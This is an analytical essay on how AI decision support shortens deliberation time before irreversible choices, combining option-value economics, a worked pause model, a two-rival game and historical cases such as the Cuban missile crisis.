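# AI decision support and the loss of deliberation time before irreversible choices

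## What AI decision support is, and where the delay in large decisions comes from

AI decision support is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data, predict outcomes or propose options for a person who then makes the decision. Armed forces, governments and companies use it for work that once took their staff days or weeks. Saving that time is usually a benefit, but less clearly so when the decision is irreversible.

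Suppose a government has an AI system that can break into the computing centres of every rival AI project and wreck them. This is a decisive AI capability, meaning one strong enough to stop or permanently overtake rivals. Intelligence officers report that one rival may have something similar within two months, and the head of government asks for advice. A year earlier, the staff would have needed three weeks to write an analysis of the rival's programme, a legal memorandum and a paper setting out the options. The AI produces all three in an hour, and they are good. No rule covers what should happen next, so the head of government could order the attack the same day.

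### Software that advises and software that acts

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date decision support to the 1970s, when the systems relied on intricate decision trees. Machine learning, which trains systems on data, has since replaced much of the work of writing rules by hand. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish three things such systems can do for their users: describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict what will happen (such as where enemy troops will move), and recommend an action. Some systems do all three, and others do only one.

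Recommending usually involves option generation, which means drawing up the possible courses of action from which a leader chooses, and the word "support" understates this role. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example in which an analyst asks for ways to strike a target, and the system pairs available aircraft or other platforms with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only forces already in the area, and the system offers one with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of the harm to civilians. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh that option against the risk that the target escapes. They make the decision, but the software has already determined what they are deciding about. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

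Unlike decision support, an autonomous weapon can select and attack a target with no further human input once someone has activated it. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, apply the same distinction to the decision to go to war. Under automated self-defence, a machine's response to a cyber attack could start the war, whereas with decision support people still make the final decision on whether to fight.

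The boundary between supporting a decision and making it depends as much on how people set a system up as on how engineers built it. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it alone. Only manual mode includes a human check, a point at which a named person must examine a proposed action and can refuse it. Having a "human in the loop" does not guarantee such a check. Erskine and Miller warn that leaders who formally keep the decision to use nuclear weapons may end up endorsing computer outputs that they can neither understand nor audit. In *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), the International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position on decisions that the law assigns to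 people, such as whether they may lawfully attack a target. It accepts outputs that inform human judgement but rejects outputs that replace it.

Most of this writing concerns targeting decisions, which are made well below the head of government in the example. In mid-2025, Blanchard and Bruun thought that using AI to support the higher goals of an operation was still more aspiration than fact. The following January, the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, ordered the development of AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The order shows how far up the chain of command the department wants to use the software, though it may not yet have a working system.

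### Irreversible choices and the time before them

An irreversible choice is one whose main effects nobody can later undo without giving up too much. Business writers know the idea through Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who called such choices "one-way doors" in a shareholder letter quoted by the Los Angeles Times in *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016). He wanted companies to make these choices slowly, with much consultation, and to make reversible ones much faster. Irreversibility comes in degrees, and a later Amazon shareholder letter allows for this by describing a one-way door as one that is "quite difficult (if not impossible)" to walk back through. The rival governments in the example could replace their computers but not recover the lost years, and the attacker could not undo the precedent it had set.

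If the attack worked as intended, some people would call it a pivotal act, meaning a deliberate step by a single actor that ends the period of acute danger from AI, for example by stopping all rival projects. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) contrasts this with a pivotal process, in which many institutions reach the same outcome through separate steps, none of which is decisive. Critch's example is a worldwide system for shutting down rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it alone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed a part. Whether anyone should plan a pivotal act is a separate dispute. An act by one government is subject only to that government's own delays, and lacks the delays built into a process spread over many institutions.

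Deliberation time is the interval between recognising a choice and committing to it. It is easily confused with decision latency, which is the total time an organisation takes to decide, whether or not anyone is thinking about the choice. A warning that sits unread in a ministry for nine days adds nine days of latency but no deliberation time.

Deliberation time gives people an opportunity to think, but they can waste it. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) studied major decisions at eight American microcomputer firms, interviewing every member of each top management team. Eisenhardt timed each decision from the first deliberate action, such as scheduling a meeting, until the firm committed itself. One firm, called Alpha in the study, spent twelve months deciding whether to develop a computer compatible with IBM's. Its sales chief recalled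 "no particular dedicated time" for the question. The executives agreed that the issue came up at a board meeting and that the chief executive settled it alone, just before the annual planning conference. Most of those twelve months seem to have contributed little to the decision.

### What fills the three weeks

Six things take up the three weeks in the example: analysis and drafting, news that arrives only as events happen, dissent and consultation, the cooling of anger and fear, moves by the other side, and queues and formalities. AI affects some of these more than others.

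AI most obviously shortens the analysis and drafting stage. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, a 20-person team in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a decision support platform, to do targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. This comparison is of staff, not days, but an office that needs a hundredth of the people for a task can usually also finish it sooner.

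Software can also shorten queues and formalities directly by filling in forms, checking that files are complete and routing them to the next desk. The time files used to spend waiting is no loss, but some formalities are more useful than they look. If the procedure requires the government's chief lawyer to sign the memorandum, the signature is a human check as long as the lawyer reads the document and feels free to refuse. Preparing the document for signature faster does no harm, but shortening the time the lawyer spends reading it might.

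AI can interpret new evidence as soon as it arrives, but it can't make the evidence arrive sooner. The rival's engineers will run their next test when they are ready, and an informant will report when it is safe to. AI can offer a forecast in the meantime, and a leader in a hurry may treat the forecast as evidence. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* lists projection and prediction among the areas in which commanders need to understand a system's limits, and adds that AI systems tend to fail in settings meaningfully different from their training data. The first use of a decisive capability would be very different from anything in that data.

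Dissent and consultation take time because other people have to read, object and receive an answer. Eisenhardt reviews earlier research that found this, including a study of 25 major decisions in which disagreements caused interruptions that led to delay, and research on British organisations in which opposition from powerful factions slowed decisions. An AI can write the foreign ministry's likely objections in seconds, but it cannot give the ministry's consent or supply a fact that only the ambassador knows. AI also may not make government agencies agree. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, often jealous of one another, and expect that they would build separate AI systems and might bring a president competing recommendations.

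People's anger and fear fade at their own speed, if at all. A leader who has just learned that a rival is two months away may see the options differently after a few nights' sleep. But strong feelings can also delay a decision. Eisenhardt cites the observation that many people find big decisions difficult under high uncertainty and put them off, so when a decision takes an ordinary three weeks, some of the delay may come from fear and not from waiting for it to fade.

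During the delay, the other side can offer talks, open a site to inspectors or back down, but it can also hide its equipment or strike first. States interpret one another's actions on the assumption that people are deliberating on the other side, with human fears and habits of signalling, and Erskine and Miller worry that AI breaks this assumption. A decision within the hour would break it by leaving the rival no time to send a signal.

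Faster drafting leaves less time for the parts of a decision that AI cannot speed up, because they happen alongside the drafting. Suppose the staff's analysis took fifteen days and the queues took six, which accounts for all twenty-one days. News, dissent, cooling and the rival's moves add nothing to the total, because they happen while the analysts write and the folder sits in queues. If the writing instead takes an hour and the queues take a day, the decision is ready on the second day, and those four parts lose almost all their time.

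Whether they lose that time depends on the procedure. They do if the head of government may act as soon as the papers are complete. If a rule requires two allies to answer first, there is still time for consultation. A mandatory pause, a required minimum interval between a recommendation and its execution, would keep some time for all four but would not ensure that anyone used it.

### Safeguard or handicap

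One position holds that the old slowness was an unplanned safeguard. Preparing a sabotage campaign might take three weeks because typing and research took that long, and in that time objections surfaced and facts changed. Losing this time matters most for irreversible choices, because mistakes can't be undone later. Decision theorists can put a value on the option to wait. Erskine and Miller add that faster decision cycles can reduce human oversight and give the algorithm's calculations more weight. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that people under time pressure struggle to verify what the system recommends. Pressure to act quickly may also come from inside the organisation that holds the capability. Critch's earlier post, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), predicts that a team with such a technology would feel pushed to use it before competitors could shut the team down or defend themselves.

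Others argue that slowness is a handicap, and that people who admire it forget decisions that came too late. Eisenhardt opens with Gavilan Computer, which had $31 million from investors and an early technical lead, lost both to delay and indecision, and filed for bankruptcy protection in 1984. Waiting can also be an irreversible choice. The government in the example makes that choice without noticing if it is still circulating drafts when its rival completes its system in week three. One reply to Critch argues that extra steps in AI projects could slow the most careful developer until its work no longer matters, or until it cuts corners on safety to catch up.

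Advocates of speed also deny that fast decisions are ill-informed. In Eisenhardt's study, the fast firms used at least as much information as the slow ones, and often more, and they considered more alternatives. They relied on current reports about their operations and markets rather than forecasts, and they took advice in layers, giving particular weight to experienced counsellors. AI could extend this pattern. Blanchard and Bruun note that software that reviews raw intelligence frees its user for higher-order thinking. The ICRC worries about the pace of war but accepts that well-designed decision support may help to reduce civilian harm.

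The American defence leadership holds this view in its strongest form. The Department of War's memorandum of January 2026 declares that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". It also creates a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary, later described barriers to fielding AI, including testing and evaluation, as "operational risks". Most of this concerns how quickly the department adopts AI, and a military could adopt software quickly but still take its time over decisions made with it. But the memorandum also orders measurements of operational cycle time, and having to report on its speed every month gives an office a reason to keep getting faster.

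The evidence that speed helps companies is fair. Kolev, Dykes and colleagues (2025), in *Fast or Slow?*, pooled 127 studies of speed in organisations and found that decision speed had a positive average effect of 0.21 on firm performance, which varied with the circumstances. How speed affects the quality of decisions is a separate question, which Shepherd (2020) calls unanswered, with few and conflicting results. A larger difficulty is that even the fast firms in Eisenhardt's study took between six weeks and four months to decide, while the slow ones took between six and eighteen months. By that standard the three weeks in the example were already quick. The study is a good reason to distrust a year of indecision, but it is not evidence about whether a head of government should decide in an hour. The firms' choices were also less final than an attack on every rival, since a company can usually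 withdraw a failed product.

The safeguard position also has a weakness, because unplanned delay does not reliably protect anyone. In the Alpha case, twelve months passed, and then one person decided alone.

Bezos belongs to both camps. In his 2015 letter to Amazon shareholders, he wanted irreversible decisions made slowly, and in the 2016 letter he wrote that most decisions should be made with about 70% of the information. These positions are consistent if people can tell in advance which decisions are irreversible. Hardly anyone on either side would defend the days a folder spends waiting in a tray. They mainly disagree about whether a government that no longer has to wait for its analysts will still wait for its critics, and how much it would lose by waiting when a rival is two months away.

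## Theory: what waiting is worth before an irreversible choice

In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value delaying a decision to build on land that could not be restored afterwards. The same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to attack its rivals' computing centres, because it requires only an irreversible choice and some chance of learning more before making it. With a few more assumptions, it also gives a rough estimate of how long to wait, and of how that changes when an AI checks the case in an hour.

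### The value of deciding later

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a project passes if its expected gains exceed its expected costs. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this comparison omits the value of waiting when the project is irreversible and more information will arrive later. Claude Henry published the same result that year.

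Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in its simplest form. A landowner can develop a tract now, or leave it wild and choose again later, after learning what each use is worth. Let D be the later value of the land if developed and W its later value if wild. An analyst who ignores the chance to learn works out the average of D and the average of W, and credits the owner who waits with whichever average is larger. But the owner who waits will choose after finding out the real values, and so gets the better of the two every time. The sum therefore omits

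E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W]),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out. This quantity is never negative, because choosing after seeing the answer can't do worse on average than choosing before. Economists call it quasi-option value.

Suppose developed land will be worth 10 and wild land either 0 or 16, with equal chances. Wild land is worth 8 on average, so a comparison of averages favours development. An owner who waits until the value of wild land is known can develop if it is 0 and preserve if it is 16, for an average of 13. The ability to decide later is therefore worth 3, even to an owner who is indifferent to risk, and developing today gives it up.

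Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck turned a similar idea into a general theory of business investment in a 1994 book. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, had already illustrated it with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected net present value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises increases that to $386. The flexibility to wait is worth the $86 difference, so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable.

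Acting at once is sometimes better than waiting. Pindyck calculates that the firm should build immediately if the factory cost less than $642, because the revenue lost by waiting a year would outweigh the protection against a fall in price. Fisher argues that the landowner's problem and the factory owner's are formally the same. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites later work by Traeger showing that the two measures are distinct but related. On either view, an irreversible act has to be better than deciding later, which is a harder test than being better than never acting.

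*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) puts the test in a form that a head of government could use. According to the paper, committing now makes sense only if the loss from waiting one more period exceeds the probability that the period will reveal the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. The value of waiting comes entirely from news that would change the decision. If a government planning to attack a rival waits and learns that the rival is even more dangerous than it feared, it has gained nothing, since it was going to attack anyway. An official who wants more time should therefore be able to say what news might lead the government to call off the attack and when that news could arrive.

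According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Bernanke similarly finds that uncertainty has no effect on the decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone acts, which Hanemann (1985) calls independent learning in *Quasi-Option Value*. This assumption fits the question of whether the report about the rival is true, but it fits less well the question of whether the government's own cyberweapon works, which the government might discover only by using it.

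The result is also best supported for all-or-nothing choices. When a decision-maker can choose how much to commit, economists have disagreed for decades about when the prospect of learning should make the first commitment smaller. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it usually should, and that the true exceptions are special cases. The argument for delay is weaker for the first small step in a campaign of gradually increasing sabotage than for an attack on every rival at once, which is close to all-or-nothing.

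A harder problem is that waiting can be irreversible too, as it would be for the government if its rival finished first. The OECD chapter describes the same problem in climate policy, where acting early commits money that can't be recovered but waiting allows irreversible warming. Option value then exists on both sides, and nobody can tell which is larger without numbers. Measured values vary widely even for environmental decisions. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation. But in a survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, the cost people attached to committing before they could learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water.

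### Speed against accuracy

A leader who knows that waiting has value still needs a rule for when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald studied that problem during the Second World War, for inspectors testing military supplies. Wald's inspector tests one item at a time, with no fixed total, and keeps a running score of how strongly the evidence favours "good batch" over "bad batch". The inspector accepts the batch when the score reaches an upper limit, rejects it at a lower limit, and otherwise tests another item. Setting the limits further apart reduces mistakes but requires more testing. In the simplest symmetrical case, cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% takes about 1.7 times as many tests on average, and cutting it from 5% to 0.1% takes about 2.6 times as many.

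AI that extracts more from each document improves this trade-off, so an organisation can reach the same accuracy sooner or make fewer mistakes in the same time. The mathematics doesn't favour either use, so the choice depends on where somebody sets the limits. But unlike Wald's inspector, who can pick up the next item at any moment, a government has to wait for new evidence to arrive.

### A worked example

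This example uses invented numbers. The government's case for attacking rests on one premise, that the rival will have a decisive capability within two months. The premise is false with probability q = 0.05. Attacking on a false premise causes a loss of L = 100, in arbitrary units. If the premise is false, events expose it at a rate of λ = 0.1 a day, or after ten days on average. The government then calls off the attack. Each day of delay causes a loss of c = 0.1, a thousandth of the loss from a mistaken attack. Before the pause begins, an AI reviews the case and catches a fraction a of false premises.

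The chance that the premise is false and that the AI has missed it is q(1−a). After a pause of T days, a fraction e^(−λT) of those errors is still hidden. The expected cost of pausing for T days and then attacking is therefore

C(T) = q(1−a)L·e^(−λT) + cT.

One more day of waiting lowers the expected loss by about λq(1−a)L·e^(−λT) and costs c. Waiting is worthwhile until those two amounts are equal, which happens at

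T* = (1/λ) ln[λqL(1−a)/c].

By Bernanke's rule, if the bracket is 1 or less, even the first day of waiting loses more than it saves, so it is best not to pause.

With no AI review, λqL is 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5. Dividing by c gives 5, whose natural logarithm is 1.61, and multiplying that by ten days gives a pause of about 16 days. If the AI catches half of the false premises, the ratio falls to 2.5 and the pause to about 9 days. If it catches 80%, the ratio is exactly 1 and there is no pause. Without AI review, the ratio also falls to 1 if a close rival raises the cost of delay to 0.5 a day. The best pause is then zero even though nobody has checked for false premises.

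| Case | Best pause | Chance of attacking on a false premise | Expected cost with best pause | Expected cost of attacking at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 16 days | 1% | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| AI catches half | 9 days | 1% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| AI catches 80% | none | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No AI review, close rival | none | 5% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The formula includes the loss from delay even when the error has already been found. Correcting for this lengthens the pauses by less than half a day.

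The chance of a mistaken attack is the same in the first three rows because a leader who follows the formula stops waiting once the remaining expected loss falls to c/λ (1 here), however much of the checking the AI has done. Better review therefore makes the decision faster but no safer, which may surprise an official who bought the software to prevent mistakes. Stopping at that point is still the right choice if the numbers are right and delay does real harm.

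Without AI, the three weeks that the staff used to take give an expected loss of 2.7, very close to the lowest available, though nobody chose that length for this reason. If AI shortens the drafting but catches no errors, and the leader attacks the same day, the expected loss rises to 5.0. If AI catches half of the errors, attacking the same day gives an expected loss of 2.5, slightly less than the old three weeks, but the chance of a mistaken attack rises from 0.6% to 2.5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how far one trusts the figure for the loss from delay.

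### Where the example is fragile

The 80% figure is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the AI catches 80% of false premises in tests, but half of the false premises in real cases come from an out-of-date file that the staff and the AI both rely on, a fault that has occurred in military targeting. The AI catches none of those, so it catches only 40% overall, and the best pause is 11 days. A leader who trusts the test result attacks at once, believing the chance of being wrong is 1% when it is 3%. A second review that draws on the same file adds little protection. Waiting helps with such errors because news from outside doesn't come from the file.

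AI may also be best at catching the errors that would have surfaced soonest anyway, such as a contradiction between two reports. The remaining errors would then take longer to emerge, so waiting would be less useful than the formula suggests. Without AI, if events exposed false premises at only 0.02 a day, the best pause would be zero, because the government would learn almost nothing from weeks of delay. Its leader would still have a 5% chance of making a terrible mistake, but waiting to reduce that risk would do more harm than good. The formula compares only attacking now with attacking later, so it can't show that the government should drop the plan.

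Suppose the AI catches half of the false premises but also flags one true premise in ten. In a hundred cases, it would flag about twelve premises, of which only two or three would be false. A leader who cancelled every flagged attack would usually be acting on a false alarm, but one who got used to ignoring flags would lose the benefit of the review. It would be better to pause longer when a premise is flagged, if the procedure allows pauses of different lengths. A flagged premise has about a 21% chance of being false, which justifies a pause of 30 days, while an unflagged premise has about a 3% chance, which justifies 10 days.

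The cost of delay is usually the least certain number, and the people who supply it often want to act. Erskine and Miller observe that people argue over whether to call the international competition in AI a race but generally agree that it feels urgent. If the true cost is 0.1 a day and the leader believes it is 0.5, the leader attacks at once, for an expected cost of 5.0 when 2.6 was possible. The opposite mistake is worse in this example. Waiting 16 days when each day costs 0.5 gives an expected cost of about 9, compared with 5 for attacking immediately. The model therefore doesn't support discounting every claim of urgency, but it does give a reason to check such claims as carefully as the intelligence, since an error in c can eliminate the whole pause.

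Assuming that each day of waiting does the same harm is also a simplification. If the intelligence is right and the rival needs two months, waiting may do almost no harm in the first few weeks and a great deal in the last few. By the report's own estimate, then, the anxious leader has time to check it, unless the plan works only if it starts early or the estimate is so loose that "two months" might mean two weeks.

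The largest simplification may be L, the cost of a mistaken attack, because a government's own estimate is likely to leave out much of the harm to other countries. Multiplying L by ten lengthens the best pause from 16 days to 39, and from zero to 23 days in the cases of the AI that catches 80% of errors and the close rival without AI. The conclusion that good AI review makes a pause unnecessary therefore holds for mistakes of moderate size. Before a war, or an act that permanently decides who controls a technology, there would be a reason to wait even with very good review.

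### Two rivals who both save time

The cost of delay, treated so far as a fixed number, depends partly on how fast the other side can act. Pindyck gives the example of a firm that cannot wait because a competitor is about to enter a market large enough for only one firm. Similarly, software that lets one government decide in an hour raises a hostile government's cost of waiting. If the rival's new speed means that each day of delay carries a 1% chance of being struck first, and being struck first would be a loss of 40, this adds 0.4 a day to the original 0.1. The result is the close-rival case, in which the pause is zero. The rival can make the same calculation about the government it threatens.

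A small game shows how this can use up the time that AI saves. Two governments each choose between pausing for the best length of time and attacking the same day. If only one attacks the same day, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both make the same choice, neither gains. The other numbers come from the worked example, with its original loss of 0.1 for each day of delay.

Without AI, if the other side pauses, a government loses 2.6 by pausing and 4.0 by rushing (a loss of 5.0 minus the gain of 1). If the other side rushes, the government loses 3.6 by pausing and 5.0 by rushing. Each government loses less by pausing whatever the other does, so both pause.

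If both governments have an AI that catches half of the false premises, each loses 1.9 by pausing and 1.5 by rushing when the other side pauses. When the other side rushes, each loses 2.9 by pausing and 2.5 by rushing. Rushing now brings the smaller loss in either case, so both governments rush and lose 2.5 each. Each would have lost only 1.9 if both had kept a nine-day pause.

The AI in this example catches errors, which makes haste less dangerous, so a smaller advantage from moving first is enough to tempt each side. The threshold for that advantage falls from 2.4 to 0.6. As a result, each government's chance of attacking on a false premise rises from 1% to 2.5%, even though its analysis has improved. Neither government would want to give up the software, because each loses less from delay, and its total loss falls slightly, from 2.6 to 2.5. Other countries don't get that benefit, and they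 face two governments that are each more than twice as likely to attack on a false premise.

Real governments can also shorten a pause a little at a time, which makes it harder to maintain. Cutting the 16-day pause by one day adds only 0.005 to the expected loss, because the loss curve is nearly flat near its minimum. A government that believes its rival pauses for 16 days therefore loses almost nothing by pausing for 15. The rival can then go to 14, and each cut looks harmless to the side making it until the pauses are quite short.

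The argument depends on an advantage in moving first. If the loser of the race could still retaliate in full, or if neither side's attack would stop the other's, a rival's speed is no reason to hurry. Nuclear states may not stay in that position. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how better sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons may put mobile nuclear forces at risk, and how shorter time frames make misperception more likely in a crisis.

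### The case that AI helps people deliberate

Economists who study AI have an argument for expecting the opposite. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from what is already known, and judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Machine learning lowers the price of prediction, which makes judgement more valuable, just as people want more butter when the price of bread falls. Somebody still has to decide what each prediction means for the organisation's goals.

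Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to take over where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. They think people have the advantage where data are sparse and values are disputed, as in strategy and command. Intelligence and planning fall in between, and there they expect AI to help people, who must work hard to guide and audit it. On this account, the head of government who receives the papers in an hour still has to decide. The machine has done the easier work of drafting, and the staff can spend the following three weeks on whether the attack is worth its consequences. That would be a large improvement on the old arrangement, in which drafting took up most of their attention.

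They also expect AI to make some conflicts slower. As more people have to exercise judgement, more of them can block a decision, and they may second-guess one another until nobody acts. Adversaries will also try to corrupt the data and provoke moral controversy. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that AI always speeds things up, but much of the added time would be decision latency rather than deliberation.

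The argument is weakest where it assumes that people will exercise more judgement because better prediction makes judgement more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in *Prediction and Judgment*, acknowledge that good data and clear judgement may be missing in war. In a formal model, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat judgement as the effort of working out what the payoff would be in each possible situation, and find that prediction and judgement are complements only as long as judgement is not too difficult. The first use of a decisive AI capability would demand very difficult judgement. A leader might respond to better predictions by thinking harder about what they imply, or by relying on them instead of thinking.

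Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* collects policy briefs from a research project on decisions to go to war. In one, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes ask whether leaders in a nuclear crisis can recognise that an adversary may be acting out of fear, and that their own side may have caused it. They use thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and on Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet leaders, to explore how AI could search past and current evidence for patterns that fit this explanation and that analysts have overlooked. Wheeler and Holmes also warn that heavy reliance on AI could depersonalise diplomacy, because trust between leaders often grows from meeting face to face. Their thought experiments can show that AI could help in this way, but not that a frightened leader would ask for the help or believe an AI analysis suggesting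 that the enemy was frightened too.

Vold makes a more practical case, about the senior commanders who advise on whether to use force. Software could narrow the list of plans that their staff must develop in detail and produce diagrams to help them picture a complicated situation. It could also warn exhausted commanders when their sleep or heart rate suggests they should rest. The last proposal would protect deliberation directly, since commanders could use time saved on drafting to sleep. Narrowing the list of plans would spare tired people some work, but it would also give the software more influence over which options are generated.

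AI could also give leaders more perspectives. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes separate models that could map paths of escalation, estimate how the adversary sees events and look for ways to end a war. These models would reduce shared errors if they relied on different data, but otherwise a leader would get several versions of the same opinion.

In the worked example, the most promising possibility is AI that makes waiting more informative. An AI that screens documents raises a, which shortens the best pause and leaves the chance of error at 1%. An AI that helps analysts work out which inspection, intercept or question would expose a false premise raises λ instead. Doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the best pause from 16 days to about 12 and halves the chance of a mistaken attack, to 0.5%. Where learning starts out very slow, raising λ can lengthen the best pause. An increase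 from 0.02 to 0.05 takes it from zero to 18 days, because analysts now learn fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. AI could therefore lengthen deliberation, but only if it is used to direct the search for evidence as well as to analyse what has already arrived.

AI could also make waiting less risky. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI in early warning and surveillance might allow more time for decisions in a nuclear crisis, which could greatly reduce the risk of unintended escalation. Benjamin Zala, in another of the briefs that Erskine collects, thinks pattern recognition could make states more confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. A government with that confidence has less to fear from a few more days of talking. But Zala wants limits on what governments use AI-assisted warning for, because the same systems can also produce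 mistaken threat assessments. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprise, partly because adversaries will corrupt the data.

How much waiting helps will vary with the person in charge. Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, suggests that flexible leaders who think in probabilities and rigid ones who follow a doctrine would handle identical machine advice differently, some questioning it and others trusting or overriding it. The share of errors that a review catches therefore depends partly on whether the leader takes its warnings seriously, which also requires time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) includes time for human review among the features of lower-risk uses of AI, and a government that uses the hours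 it has saved to act sooner removes that feature.

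## Historical cases: what extra days and minutes changed

In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and about fifteen advisers had most of a week to decide how to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and they changed their minds during that time. This and a few other cases give a rough idea of what news or arguments emerge during a delay, how long they take to emerge, and whether faster analysis would produce them sooner.

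### Cuba, October 1962

Kennedy learned of the missiles on the morning of Tuesday 16 October, and his group leaned towards bombing them at its first meeting. According to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the meeting ended with the Pentagon studying a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, while the State Department looked for a way to act promptly without losing allies. The group also discussed diplomacy, including an appeal to the Organization of American States. But Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, stressed that any strike had to come before the missiles became operational, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the record, October 16*. That gave the group a deadline, though nobody knew exactly when it would fall.

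McNamara also raised the idea of a naval blockade that same evening. Over the next two days George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that a surprise attack on a small country would look like Pearl Harbor, and the president's brother Robert took up the argument. On Thursday new photographs showed sites for longer-range missiles, which some advisers saw as a further reason to attack. Late that night Kennedy dictated a note saying that opinion had switched during the day from an air strike to a blockade. On Friday the Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed Kennedy to attack, and the advisers disagreed again. They split into two groups, which each wrote up one option and then criticised the other's paper.

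Kennedy heard both cases on Saturday. JFK: The Last Speech's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026) records one argument for the blockade, that it avoided a sudden military move that might escalate to general war. Kennedy pointed out a drawback: more missiles would become operational while it lasted, and they did. General Maxwell Taylor reported that the Joint Chiefs still wanted an air strike on the following Tuesday, when their forces could be ready. Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on Monday 22 October under the milder name of "quarantine".

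Two months later, Kennedy remarked in the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962) that if the government had had to act in the first 24 hours, it would probably not have "chosen as prudently as we finally did". When he showed the evidence to members of Congress that Monday, several of them wanted a different course, and he thought they would have agreed with his choice if they had spent the same five days on the alternatives. They are about as close as the case comes to a control group, since they had the same evidence without the time. But the comparison is limited because they had not heard the advisers' arguments and would not have to answer for the result. Kennedy was also speaking after a success, when any leader would be inclined to remember the process as careful.

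Dissent and consultation seem to have mattered most in that first week. The main news, the discovery of longer-range missile sites, pushed the other way. Soviet leaders made no important moves because they did not know that the Americans had found the missiles. Tempers may have cooled after Tuesday, but nobody can separate that from the effect of hearing good objections. Queues and paperwork hardly mattered, although the Joint Chiefs' preference for acting the following Tuesday suggests that military preparation would have taken some of the week anyway.

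In the second week, Soviet ships stopped short of the blockade line, Nikita Khrushchev sent two letters with different terms, and Kennedy's advisers argued about which to answer. Most of them wanted to ignore the second, in which Khrushchev asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey, but Kennedy thought many people would see such a trade as fair. The Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba on 28 October, after Robert Kennedy had privately assured its ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed too. An air strike would have left no opportunity for any of this. In the interview, Kennedy said the blockade's main advantage was "permitting other steps if this one was unsuccessful".

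AI could have produced the target lists, sortie counts and legal papers on Tuesday morning, probably along with a blockade option. But the blockade was on the table within a day anyway. The advisers took until Thursday to prefer it and until Saturday to settle on it, so persuasion was the slow part. Faster staff work might even have done harm if it had put a finished strike plan in front of Kennedy on Tuesday evening, when support for a strike was highest. American officials learned only in 1992 that Soviet troops in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. This was the most important missing fact, and software working from the American files of 1962 could have warned of the possibility, as a good analyst could, but could not have confirmed it.

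### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Officers who watch for missile attacks have minutes to think. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes, and that of a submarine-launched missile at less. A president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to former defence secretary Robert Gates in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

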